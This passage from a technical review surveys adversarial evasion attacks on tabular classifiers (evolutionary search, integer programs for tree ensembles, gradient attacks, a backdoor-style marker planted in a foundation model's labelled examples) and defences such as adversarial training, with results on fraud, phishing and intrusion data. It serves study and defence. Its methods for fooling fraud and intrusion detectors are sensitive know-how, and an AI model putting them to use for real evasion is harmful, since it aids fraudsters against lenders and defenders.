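MOEVA, short for Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, keeps a population of candidates, which are modified versions of the original input. In each generation it combines and mutates them, then selects which to keep. Its three objectives are to make the classifier wrong, to stay close to the original input, and to satisfy the rules that link features. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

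MOEVA needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on trees as well as neural networks. It can also make several changes at once, for example by taking a new device from one parent and a new card from the other. That helps when neither change raises the score alone, which can make Universal Greedy fail.

This flexibility takes many queries. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, MOEVA ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates each, or about 10,000 queries per input. Running it longer sometimes lowered its success rate, which peaked at 100 generations against one loan model and was lower after 1,000. The paper's explanation is that once the whole population lies on the Pareto front, the algorithm has to discard some of it and may throw away a valid evasion. A population ten times as large removed the problem but took 3.4 times as long. Saving every valid evasion when it first appears should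 also work and would add almost no overhead.

### Solving for the cheapest evasion of a tree ensemble

PGD has no useful gradient to follow on decision trees, because their score is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) used those thresholds to write the search for the nearest evasion as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

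Take again the applicant who earns $40,000 and can fake extra income at $1 per dollar, and suppose the lender's trees test income at $43,200 and $60,000. The program, adapted here to dollars, works as follows:

1. Each threshold gets a variable. Let p₁ = 1 if the new income is below $43,200, and p₂ = 1 if it is below $60,000. The condition p₁ ≤ p₂ rules out an income that is below the first threshold but not the second.
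2. Each leaf gets a variable. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must agree with the thresholds on the path that leads to it.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a score on the target side.
4. Subject to these conditions, the solver minimises the total cost. Income contributes 3,200 · (1 − p₁) + 16,800 · (1 − p₂).

A stated income of $43,200 therefore costs $3,200, and one of $60,000 costs $20,000. The method needs no grid, because all values between two neighbouring thresholds get the same score. Kantchelian and colleagues minimised distances, with an optional weight for each feature, but the same method works for any cost that is a sum of costs for individual features.

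They also proved that finding any evasion of a tree ensemble, even without minimizing its cost, is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making every clause of a logical formula true. Each of the m clauses becomes a tree that contributes 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The total is positive only when all the clauses are true, so an algorithm that finds an evasion also solves the 3-SAT problem.

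In practice, Kantchelian and colleagues found the solver's running times acceptable for common models. Their faster method changes one feature at a time, quickly calculating how the ensemble's score responds. It closely resembles hill climbing and does not guarantee a minimum, but it was fast enough to generate more than 11 million evasions for training a more robust model.

The methods differ in what they need and what they can promise:

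| Method | Needs | Costs it can express | Guarantee | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | Assigned class | Any positive price per change | Lowest cost in the graph | Number of cheaper inputs |
| Universal Greedy | Scores | Any positive price per change | None | Steps × possible changes per step |
| PGD | Gradients | Norms and weighted sums with a fast projection | None | Number of steps |
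| MOEVA | Scores | Any cost it can calculate | None | Generations × new candidates |
| Integer program | Every threshold and leaf | Sums over features | Lowest cost overall | Thresholds and leaves, exponentially at worst |

### Gradient first, evolution second

An older gradient attack called CPGD turns feasibility rules, including those that link features, into penalties. For example, if a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, the penalty is the distance from its term to the nearer value. CPGD rarely succeeded, because it had to fool the model and reduce the penalties at the same time.

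*Constrained Adaptive Attack* presents CAPGD, an improved version of CPGD. CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls, keeps some momentum from the previous step, and starts once from the original input and once from a random point nearby. After each step, it recalculates any feature that is defined by a formula from other features. CAPGD succeeded on every input where CPGD or another gradient attack succeeded, and on 6,597 inputs where both failed.

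The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD failed. The researchers tested it on four data sets with five neural networks each. They also tested a graph search based on work by Kulynych and colleagues and by Kireev and colleagues. Every attack could change an input by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack in five of the 20 settings, with the running time in seconds in brackets. RLN and STG are two of the neural networks.

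| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | Graph search | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% (8) | 90.9% (444) | 17.5% (165) | 11.0% (58) |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% (1) | 38.9% (147) | 0.8% (50) | 0.0% (10) |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% (3) | 53.0% (191) | 55.4% (60) | 53.6% (57) |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% (7) | 13.0% (816) | 0.0% (157) | 0.0% (182) |
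| Intensive-care patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% (5) | 73.1% (10,472) | 13.9% (77) | 5.3% (25) |

CAA had the best result or tied for it in 19 of the 20 settings. Graph search won the other, loans with STG, by 0.6 points. CAPGD or MOEVA succeeded on all but five of the inputs where graph search did. CAPGD also succeeded on 477 inputs where every other attack failed, and MOEVA on 953, so it makes sense to combine them. Running CAPGD, the gradient attack, first made CAA up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeded, this extra stage added 8% to 16% to the running time.

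The botnet result for TabNet is an exception. The gradient attack had no effect, while graph search reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%. Graph search tries actual changes, so it can find evasions that following the gradient misses.

Three aspects of the test help to explain why graph search did so badly elsewhere, and the first is the size of the graph. The search split each numeric feature into 150 values and stopped after 100 iterations. The botnet data has 432 changeable features, so a single expansion could generate about 64,000 neighbours. The search could therefore run for a long time and still explore only a few combinations.

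It also had no way to handle rules that link features, and the researchers counted an invalid input as a failed attack.

The L2 limit probably mattered too. With 63 features, as in the phishing data, an attacker can change all of them by about 0.063 each and stay within 0.5. PGD can do this in a few steps, but graph search needs 63 edges. If each changed feature added a fixed penalty, the same attack would incur all 63 penalties, and a search that makes two well-chosen changes would look much better.

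Kireev and colleagues' comparison with PGD and the one in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* have opposite winners, and each winner was designed for the cost measure used in its comparison. No published benchmark appears to compare graph search, gradient attacks and evolutionary search using the same prices. Neither result therefore shows which attack would be best for, say, a loan applicant who can change 28 features at prices from $0.10 to $10,000.

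### Cost and database rules together

*CaFA* handles linked features by learning the rules between them from the data, running a gradient attack that mostly ignores those rules, and then repairing the result with a solver. The rules are denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold together. For example, a web address cannot contain more digits than characters. The mining tool accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training records violate it.

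The gradient attack, TabPGD, scales its steps to the range of each feature and changes no ordered feature by more than a thirtieth of its range. For a categorical feature, it sums the gradients from all steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. An optional routine then repeats the attack, freezing the least useful feature each time, so that fewer features change. Finally, the solver searches for a small set of features that it can alter to satisfy the mined rules.

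On a set of phishing pages, the repair raised the share of TabPGD's modified inputs that both fooled the network and obeyed the rules from 19.3% to 67.0%. The share that obeyed the rules rose from 19.4% to 88.5%, while the share that fooled the network fell from 99.8% to 78.5%.

The next table compares this combined success rate for attacks on ordinary neural networks. The bank data is about which customers will buy a service, and the census data is about who earns above a certain income.

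| Data set | CaFA | CaFA with freezing | MOEVA | CPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 67.0% | 58.5% | 43.5% | 3.4% |
| Bank | 28.4% | 27.3% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Census | 32.5% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 25.4% |

CaFA was also roughly as fast as plain PGD, although the solver was a bottleneck. It is less clear whether CaFA or MOEVA would cost an attacker less. On the phishing data, MOEVA changed fewer features on average (2.0, against 3.1 for CaFA with freezing), but its largest change averaged 20% of a feature's range, against 2% for CaFA. Whether two large changes cost more than three small ones depends on the cost of changing each feature, which CaFA's measure of effort does not include.

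The mined rules are also imperfect. On the bank data, about 12% of genuine test records broke at least one of them. The researchers therefore also tried the attacks by hand on 11 real phishing pages, and disguised up to about 55% of the pages. For one page, they made the address one character longer, with one fewer digit, and hid a mail command in code that never runs. On these pages, attacks that used the mined rules did no better than attacks that only kept the number of changed features small. The rules did not capture some finer dependencies, such as those between different proportions of links.

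### Foundation models and the random-noise test

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a large collection of tables, then classifies new rows using labelled examples supplied with them, without further training. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and an XGBoost model of boosted trees, all used to detect malicious network traffic.

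Their attack trains a small neural network to imitate the target's scores, runs 50 steps of PGD on the imitation, and submits the result to the real model. Because it doesn't need the target's gradients, it can be used even against trees, provided that the attacker can see scores. The imitations agreed with their targets on about 98% to 99% of unmodified inputs.

The study also included random noise as a control. For each attack, the researchers shifted every feature by a random amount within the same L∞ limit, measured in standard deviations, and counted how often this noise fooled the model. Comparing an attack with this baseline shows how much of its success is due to its strategy. Dyrmishi and colleagues, though, excluded purely random methods from their review because they have no real attack strategy.

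On the CIC-IDS2017 data set, the attack on TabICL beat noise by 35.1 percentage points at a limit of 0.05. At 0.50 the gap had shrunk to 0.6 points, because noise fooled the model almost as often. A high success rate at that limit therefore shows that TabICL is fragile, but is little evidence of the attack's quality. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from household devices, the gap instead grew from 0.1 to 51.4 points. XGBoost was vulnerable too. On N-BaIoT at a limit of 0.50, the attack changed 64.7% of its correct decisions, while noise changed 26.1%.

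Nassiri and colleagues allowed every feature to change and assigned no costs to the changes, so these rates describe the models and not what an attacker could achieve with real traffic. Unlike ordinary classifiers, these models use labelled examples at prediction time, and the study also tested an attack that tampers with them. On CIC-IDS2017, it put a marker pattern and a false "benign" label on ten of the 2,000 examples. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the marker as benign, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. This is not an evasion attack in the usual sense, since it changes the examples as well as the input, and a cost function that covers only the input's features would not account for it.

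The same kind of control for graph search would pick random sets of changes that fit the budget and use as many queries as the search does. Kulynych and colleagues came close to this when they replaced their heuristic with random numbers, but Kireev and colleagues included no such test. It might have been informative on their card payments. With a $10 budget, a payment has 300 affordable versions (60 email domains times five device types). After 3,000 random tries, the chance of having missed any particular version is about 1 in 20,000. A fraudster who guessed at random would therefore find almost every evasion within the budget, using about as many queries as the graph search needs.

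## What can a defender learn from the cost an attack finds?

If an attack finds an evasion that costs $50, the minimal adversarial cost for that input is at most $50. A defender usually wants to know that nothing cheaper works, which only a search that rules out every cheaper input can show.

| Outcome of the search | Minimal adversarial cost |
|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search, or A* with an admissible heuristic, finds an evasion for $50 | Exactly $50 |
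| Weighted A* with w = 5 finds one for $50 | Between $10 and $50 |
| Universal Greedy finds one for $50 | At most $50 |
| A search with an unlimited queue runs out of nodes within $50 | Above $50 |
| Universal Greedy finds nothing within $50 | Unknown |

The cost Universal Greedy finds is only an upper bound on the minimum, and in rare cases it is more than 100 times the minimum, which can mislead a defender. If the attack spends $20.10 when a $0.20 email address would have been enough, a defender who takes $20.10 as the price of evasion will wrongly think the payment is safe from anyone with $10.

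A greedy attack's success rate is a lower bound on the share of inputs that an attacker with the same budget could get through, because every evasion it finds is real. The classifier's accuracy under the greedy attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack with that budget.

A weak attack can also rank models' robustness in the wrong order, because it may miss more evasions on one model than on another. Zeng and colleagues saw a ranking reverse on the IEEECIS card payments. When a black-box attack could produce invalid records, a neural network held up best of three models and boosted trees worst. After the researchers discarded the invalid records, the trees ranked first and the network last. Neither ranking shows which model would best withstand an attacker who produces only valid records.

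### Hiding which website a person visits

An upper bound is more useful when the person searching for an evasion is also the one who has to make the changes. Kulynych and colleagues studied such a case, website fingerprinting. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection uses a classifier to guess from the pattern of packets whether someone is visiting a site on a watch list. Here the classifier is the threat, and evading it protects the user. If adding 20 dummy packets fools the classifier, the user needs no more than 20 for protection against it.

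The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial kernel. Its inputs were the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and 100 points along the running packet count. It was right 97.8% of the time on traffic from the anonymity network Tor, half of it from 90 censored websites and half from other popular sites. The researchers tried to disguise 577 recordings that the classifier had classified as visits to censored sites, each with fewer than 2,000 packets.

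Adding a packet does not change the classifier's inputs by a fixed distance, so no admissible heuristic was available. The attack instead used hill climbing and ranked each modified recording by the classifier's confidence. It disguised all 577 recordings, taking 0.8 seconds on average. It added 12 packets on average and at most 52, to recordings that averaged 1,750 packets. Random search took 0.3 seconds and succeeded almost every time, but it added many more packets. The classifier was therefore easy to fool, and ranking by confidence mainly reduced the number of packets added.

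Four existing defences did much worse, adding as many as 3,000 packets. Three of them succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time. BuFLO succeeded more often, but it is wasteful by design and added the most packets. CS-BuFLO and WTF-PAD added fewer packets than hill climbing in five cases, but failed in all five.

The comparison favours the search, which had the complete recording and could query the eavesdropper's exact classifier. A deployed defence has to add packets as the traffic flows, without knowing which classifier the eavesdropper uses. Kulynych and colleagues did not test whether their disguises fool other classifiers. They call their result a tight upper bound on the cost of a defence, but they had no lower bound to compare it with, so the true minimum may be well below 12 packets.

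### Why training needs a faster attack

A defender who finds cheap evasions will want to remove them. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the most common defence for tabular models is adversarial training, which they found in 18 studies. It trains the model on modified inputs, so that it learns to classify them correctly. With a budget ε, the aim is to choose the model's parameters θ to solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max loss(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

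where y is the correct class. The inner maximum is an attack, and training has to repeat it for every example each time the model changes.

Graph search is too slow for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues trained for 400 passes over the card-payment data. If each example needed a one-second search in every pass, training on even 100,000 examples would take more than a year. They replaced the search with 20 steps of the gradient attack PGD and relaxed the costs to allow partial changes.

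The relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the relaxed region contains every input the attacker can reach within the budget, and some impossible ones. A model that withstood the worst point in this region would withstand every real attack within the budget. But PGD may not find the worst point, so the researchers still tested the trained models with graph search. The impossible inputs also make training stricter than necessary, which can reduce accuracy.

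To defend against a profit-seeking attacker, training gives each example its own budget, equal to the attacker's gain from that example minus the profit margin τ. With τ = $50, training defends a $200 payment against changes that cost the attacker up to $150, and leaves a $15 payment unprotected. A lower τ gives a stronger defence.

### Fixed budgets and profits

The defender can mask every feature the attacker can change, replacing it with zero in both training and use. None of the modelled attacks can then affect the model, so a more complicated defence is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate model than masking does.

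| Data set | No defence | Changeable features masked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEECIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On TwitterBot, the changeable features add almost nothing, so the defender can drop them. Kireev and colleagues tested adversarial training only on the other two data sets, where it can lower accuracy by up to 7 points on one and 12.4 on the other before masking the changeable features becomes the better choice.

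| Defence | Attacker with a fixed budget | Profit-seeking attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed budget | Works up to about the assumed budget | Helps on IEEECIS, hardly at all on HomeCredit |
| Trained against a profit margin | Helps on both data sets | Works on IEEECIS, partly on HomeCredit |

The defence against a fixed budget fails if the defender badly underestimates the attacker's budget. An attacker with $1,000 still made a high profit against a model trained for a $10 budget. But assuming a large budget can reduce accuracy, and on IEEECIS, training against a $30 budget reduced it so much that masking the features was preferable. That budget covers all three possible changes, so the model had to resist every one of them, and keeping the features brought little benefit.

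On HomeCredit, training against a budget of $4,000 raised the profit of a profit-seeking attacker. The attacker gains the whole loan, and a successful attack on an undefended model was worth between $400,000 and $600,000 on average. Someone who wants at least $400,000 from a $500,000 loan can spend $100,000, which is 25 times the budget used in training. Part of the increase may also come from averaging profit over successful attacks only. If a defence stops a $100,000 fraud but not a $500,000 one, the average profit rises from $300,000 to $500,000, although the lender loses less.

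Training against a profit margin can protect the largest loans. With τ at $1 million, it cut the attack's success rate on HomeCredit by 40% without affecting accuracy. This is plausible because only loans above $1 million then have a budget above zero, so training leaves most applications unchanged.

For the same accuracy, profit-based training consistently left a profit-seeking attacker with less profit than budget-based training did. Against attackers with a fixed budget, budget-based training did better at small budgets and profit-based training did better at the largest. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend the profit-based defence when the attacker's aim is unknown.

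That defence is less predictable if the attacker can also raise the payment amount. On IEEECIS, it still made models more robust than no defence, but some models trained with a high τ withstood attacks better than models trained with a low one. The researchers suggest this happened because they assumed a constant gain during training.

### Defences since 2023

In a 2023 follow-up, Kireev and colleagues tightened the relaxed region. The earlier version let a payment be 90% gmail.com and 80% icloud.com at once, but the new one requires the shares of all categories to add up to 100%. It also assigns each category its own cost. Neural networks trained this way were more accurate than those trained with the earlier method, with and without an attack, at every budget tested.

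They also found a way to protect decision trees:

1. Train a neural network whose first layer turns each category, such as an email domain, into a list of numbers. Adversarial training applies only to this layer.
2. Merge categories whose numbers are close together.
3. Train the trees on the merged categories in the usual way.

If a fraudster switches between two email domains in the same group, the trees receive the same input, so their prediction doesn't change.

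| Data set and budget | Model | Accuracy lost without an attack | Accuracy gained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS, $10 | Random forest | 2.6 points | 33.0 points |
| IEEECIS, $10 | LightGBM | 1.9 points | 24.6 points |
| Bank applications, $1 | Random forest | 6.5 points | 23.0 points |
| Card transactions, $100 | LightGBM | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attackers are active. If all errors are equally bad, the LightGBM defence on IEEECIS is worth using when the model is under attack more than about 7% of the time. On the simulated card transactions, the threshold is 57%.

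A defender can also run the search inside the training loop, if they use it sparingly. Melo, Bravo and colleagues did this for boosted trees on about 34 million online card transactions in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). They attacked only 5% of the frauds in the training data and waited for the trees to finish training before each new round of attacks. Fraud experts helped set the costs on a scale from 0 to 100, where faking network details costs 3 and switching to another stolen card costs 49. The attack also updated features that the fraudster cannot edit directly, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours.

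The defence prevented a drop in detection performance of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing. Without an attack, the defence reduced performance by 4% to 7%. Training against a larger budget did not always help. A model trained against a budget of 30, which is not enough for a new card, withstood small attacks better than those trained against larger ones.

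Adversarial training has had mixed results for neural networks. In *TabularBench*, it raised one network's accuracy under attack on loan data from 0.0% to 63.0% and slightly improved its accuracy without an attack. On the same data, it cut TabNet's accuracy without an attack from 67.4% to 0.0%. Zeng and colleagues found adversarial training to be the best defence for a neural network on their three data sets with feasibility rules. Clipping extreme values, a simpler defence, did not reliably help.

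A defender can change the labelled examples that a tabular foundation model relies on instead of retraining the model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gradually replaces these examples with adversarially modified ones. This raised accuracy under attack on loan data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still well below the 81.5% of an adversarially trained conventional network. For malware detection on Android phones, *DeepTrust* (2025) adapts a faster form of adversarial training to yes-or-no features.

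The accuracies under attack in these studies are all upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. Certified defences come with a proof of robustness, but *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that they often scale poorly to tabular data with many features and mixed constraints.

### When the price list is wrong

A defender rarely knows an attacker's true costs and has to estimate them. Low estimates are safe for measuring a model's weakness, since they can only make the minimal adversarial cost look too low. If the estimate for every step is within a factor k of its true cost, the estimated minimal cost is also within a factor k of the true minimum, because an attack's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps.

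Success rates can change more sharply, because a small error in a price may determine whether the attacker can afford a change. If stolen cards cost $9 instead of the assumed $20, an attacker with $10 could afford every change on IEEECIS, and Universal Greedy's success rate at that budget should rise from 45% to roughly the 57% it reached with $30. Doubling the price of a device or an email address would hardly matter, because the attacker could still afford both. Prices close to the budget are therefore the most important to check.

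Deciding which features an attacker can change at all matters even more. Zeng and colleagues' attack on the IEEECIS payments found 93.7 valid evasions on average when it could alter any feature, but only 4.3 when it was limited to the fields they judged a fraudster could control.

The price list also affects which evidence a defended model can safely use. When Kireev and colleagues gave every new email domain the same low price, a defended model could use hardly any of them as evidence. Their follow-up work priced domains separately, so an expensive domain remained good evidence that a payment was legitimate. As the assumed budget grew, the accuracy of the defended models fell steeply for budgets below $1, levelled off, and fell again once the attacker could afford the more expensive domains.

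Even a small error in the feature costs assumed during training can make a classifier much less accurate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, studied people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, from a linear classifier. They proved that for any two different sets of relative feature costs, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under the first set is wrong half the time under the second.

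That is a worst case, but they also calculated the damage for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The extra error is

Φ(a) − ½ · [Φ(a − e) + Φ(a + e)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is half the distance between the class centres, and e is the error in predicting how far people will move. Both a and e are in standard deviations. With a = 2, an error of e = 0.5 adds only 1.4 percentage points of mistakes, while e = 2 adds 22.7.

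Misjudging the price of a feature does the most harm when the feature is cheap. An attacker willing to spend $20 can move a feature by 100 units at $0.20 each, but by 200 units at $0.10. The same ten-cent error on a $10 price changes the distance by only about 1%. This matters less on IEEECIS because a fraudster can change the device only once, however little it costs.

Deliberately low cost estimates can also fail. A lender who expects everyone to inflate their application may set the approval threshold so high that qualified applicants cannot meet it, because changing their applications costs them more than the lender assumed. This is less of a concern in fraud detection, where honest customers have little reason to disguise their payments. There, low estimates mainly make the detector give up accuracy to guard against attacks that are too costly for anyone to carry out.

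One remedy is to train against a range of plausible costs and minimise the error under the worst of them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposed this objective, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld developed algorithms for linear classifiers that provably approach the best solution. Their method penalises the dual norm of the coefficients, which measures the score gained per unit of cost and also appears in the A* heuristic for linear models. This penalty reduces the classifier's reliance on features that can be changed at low cost.
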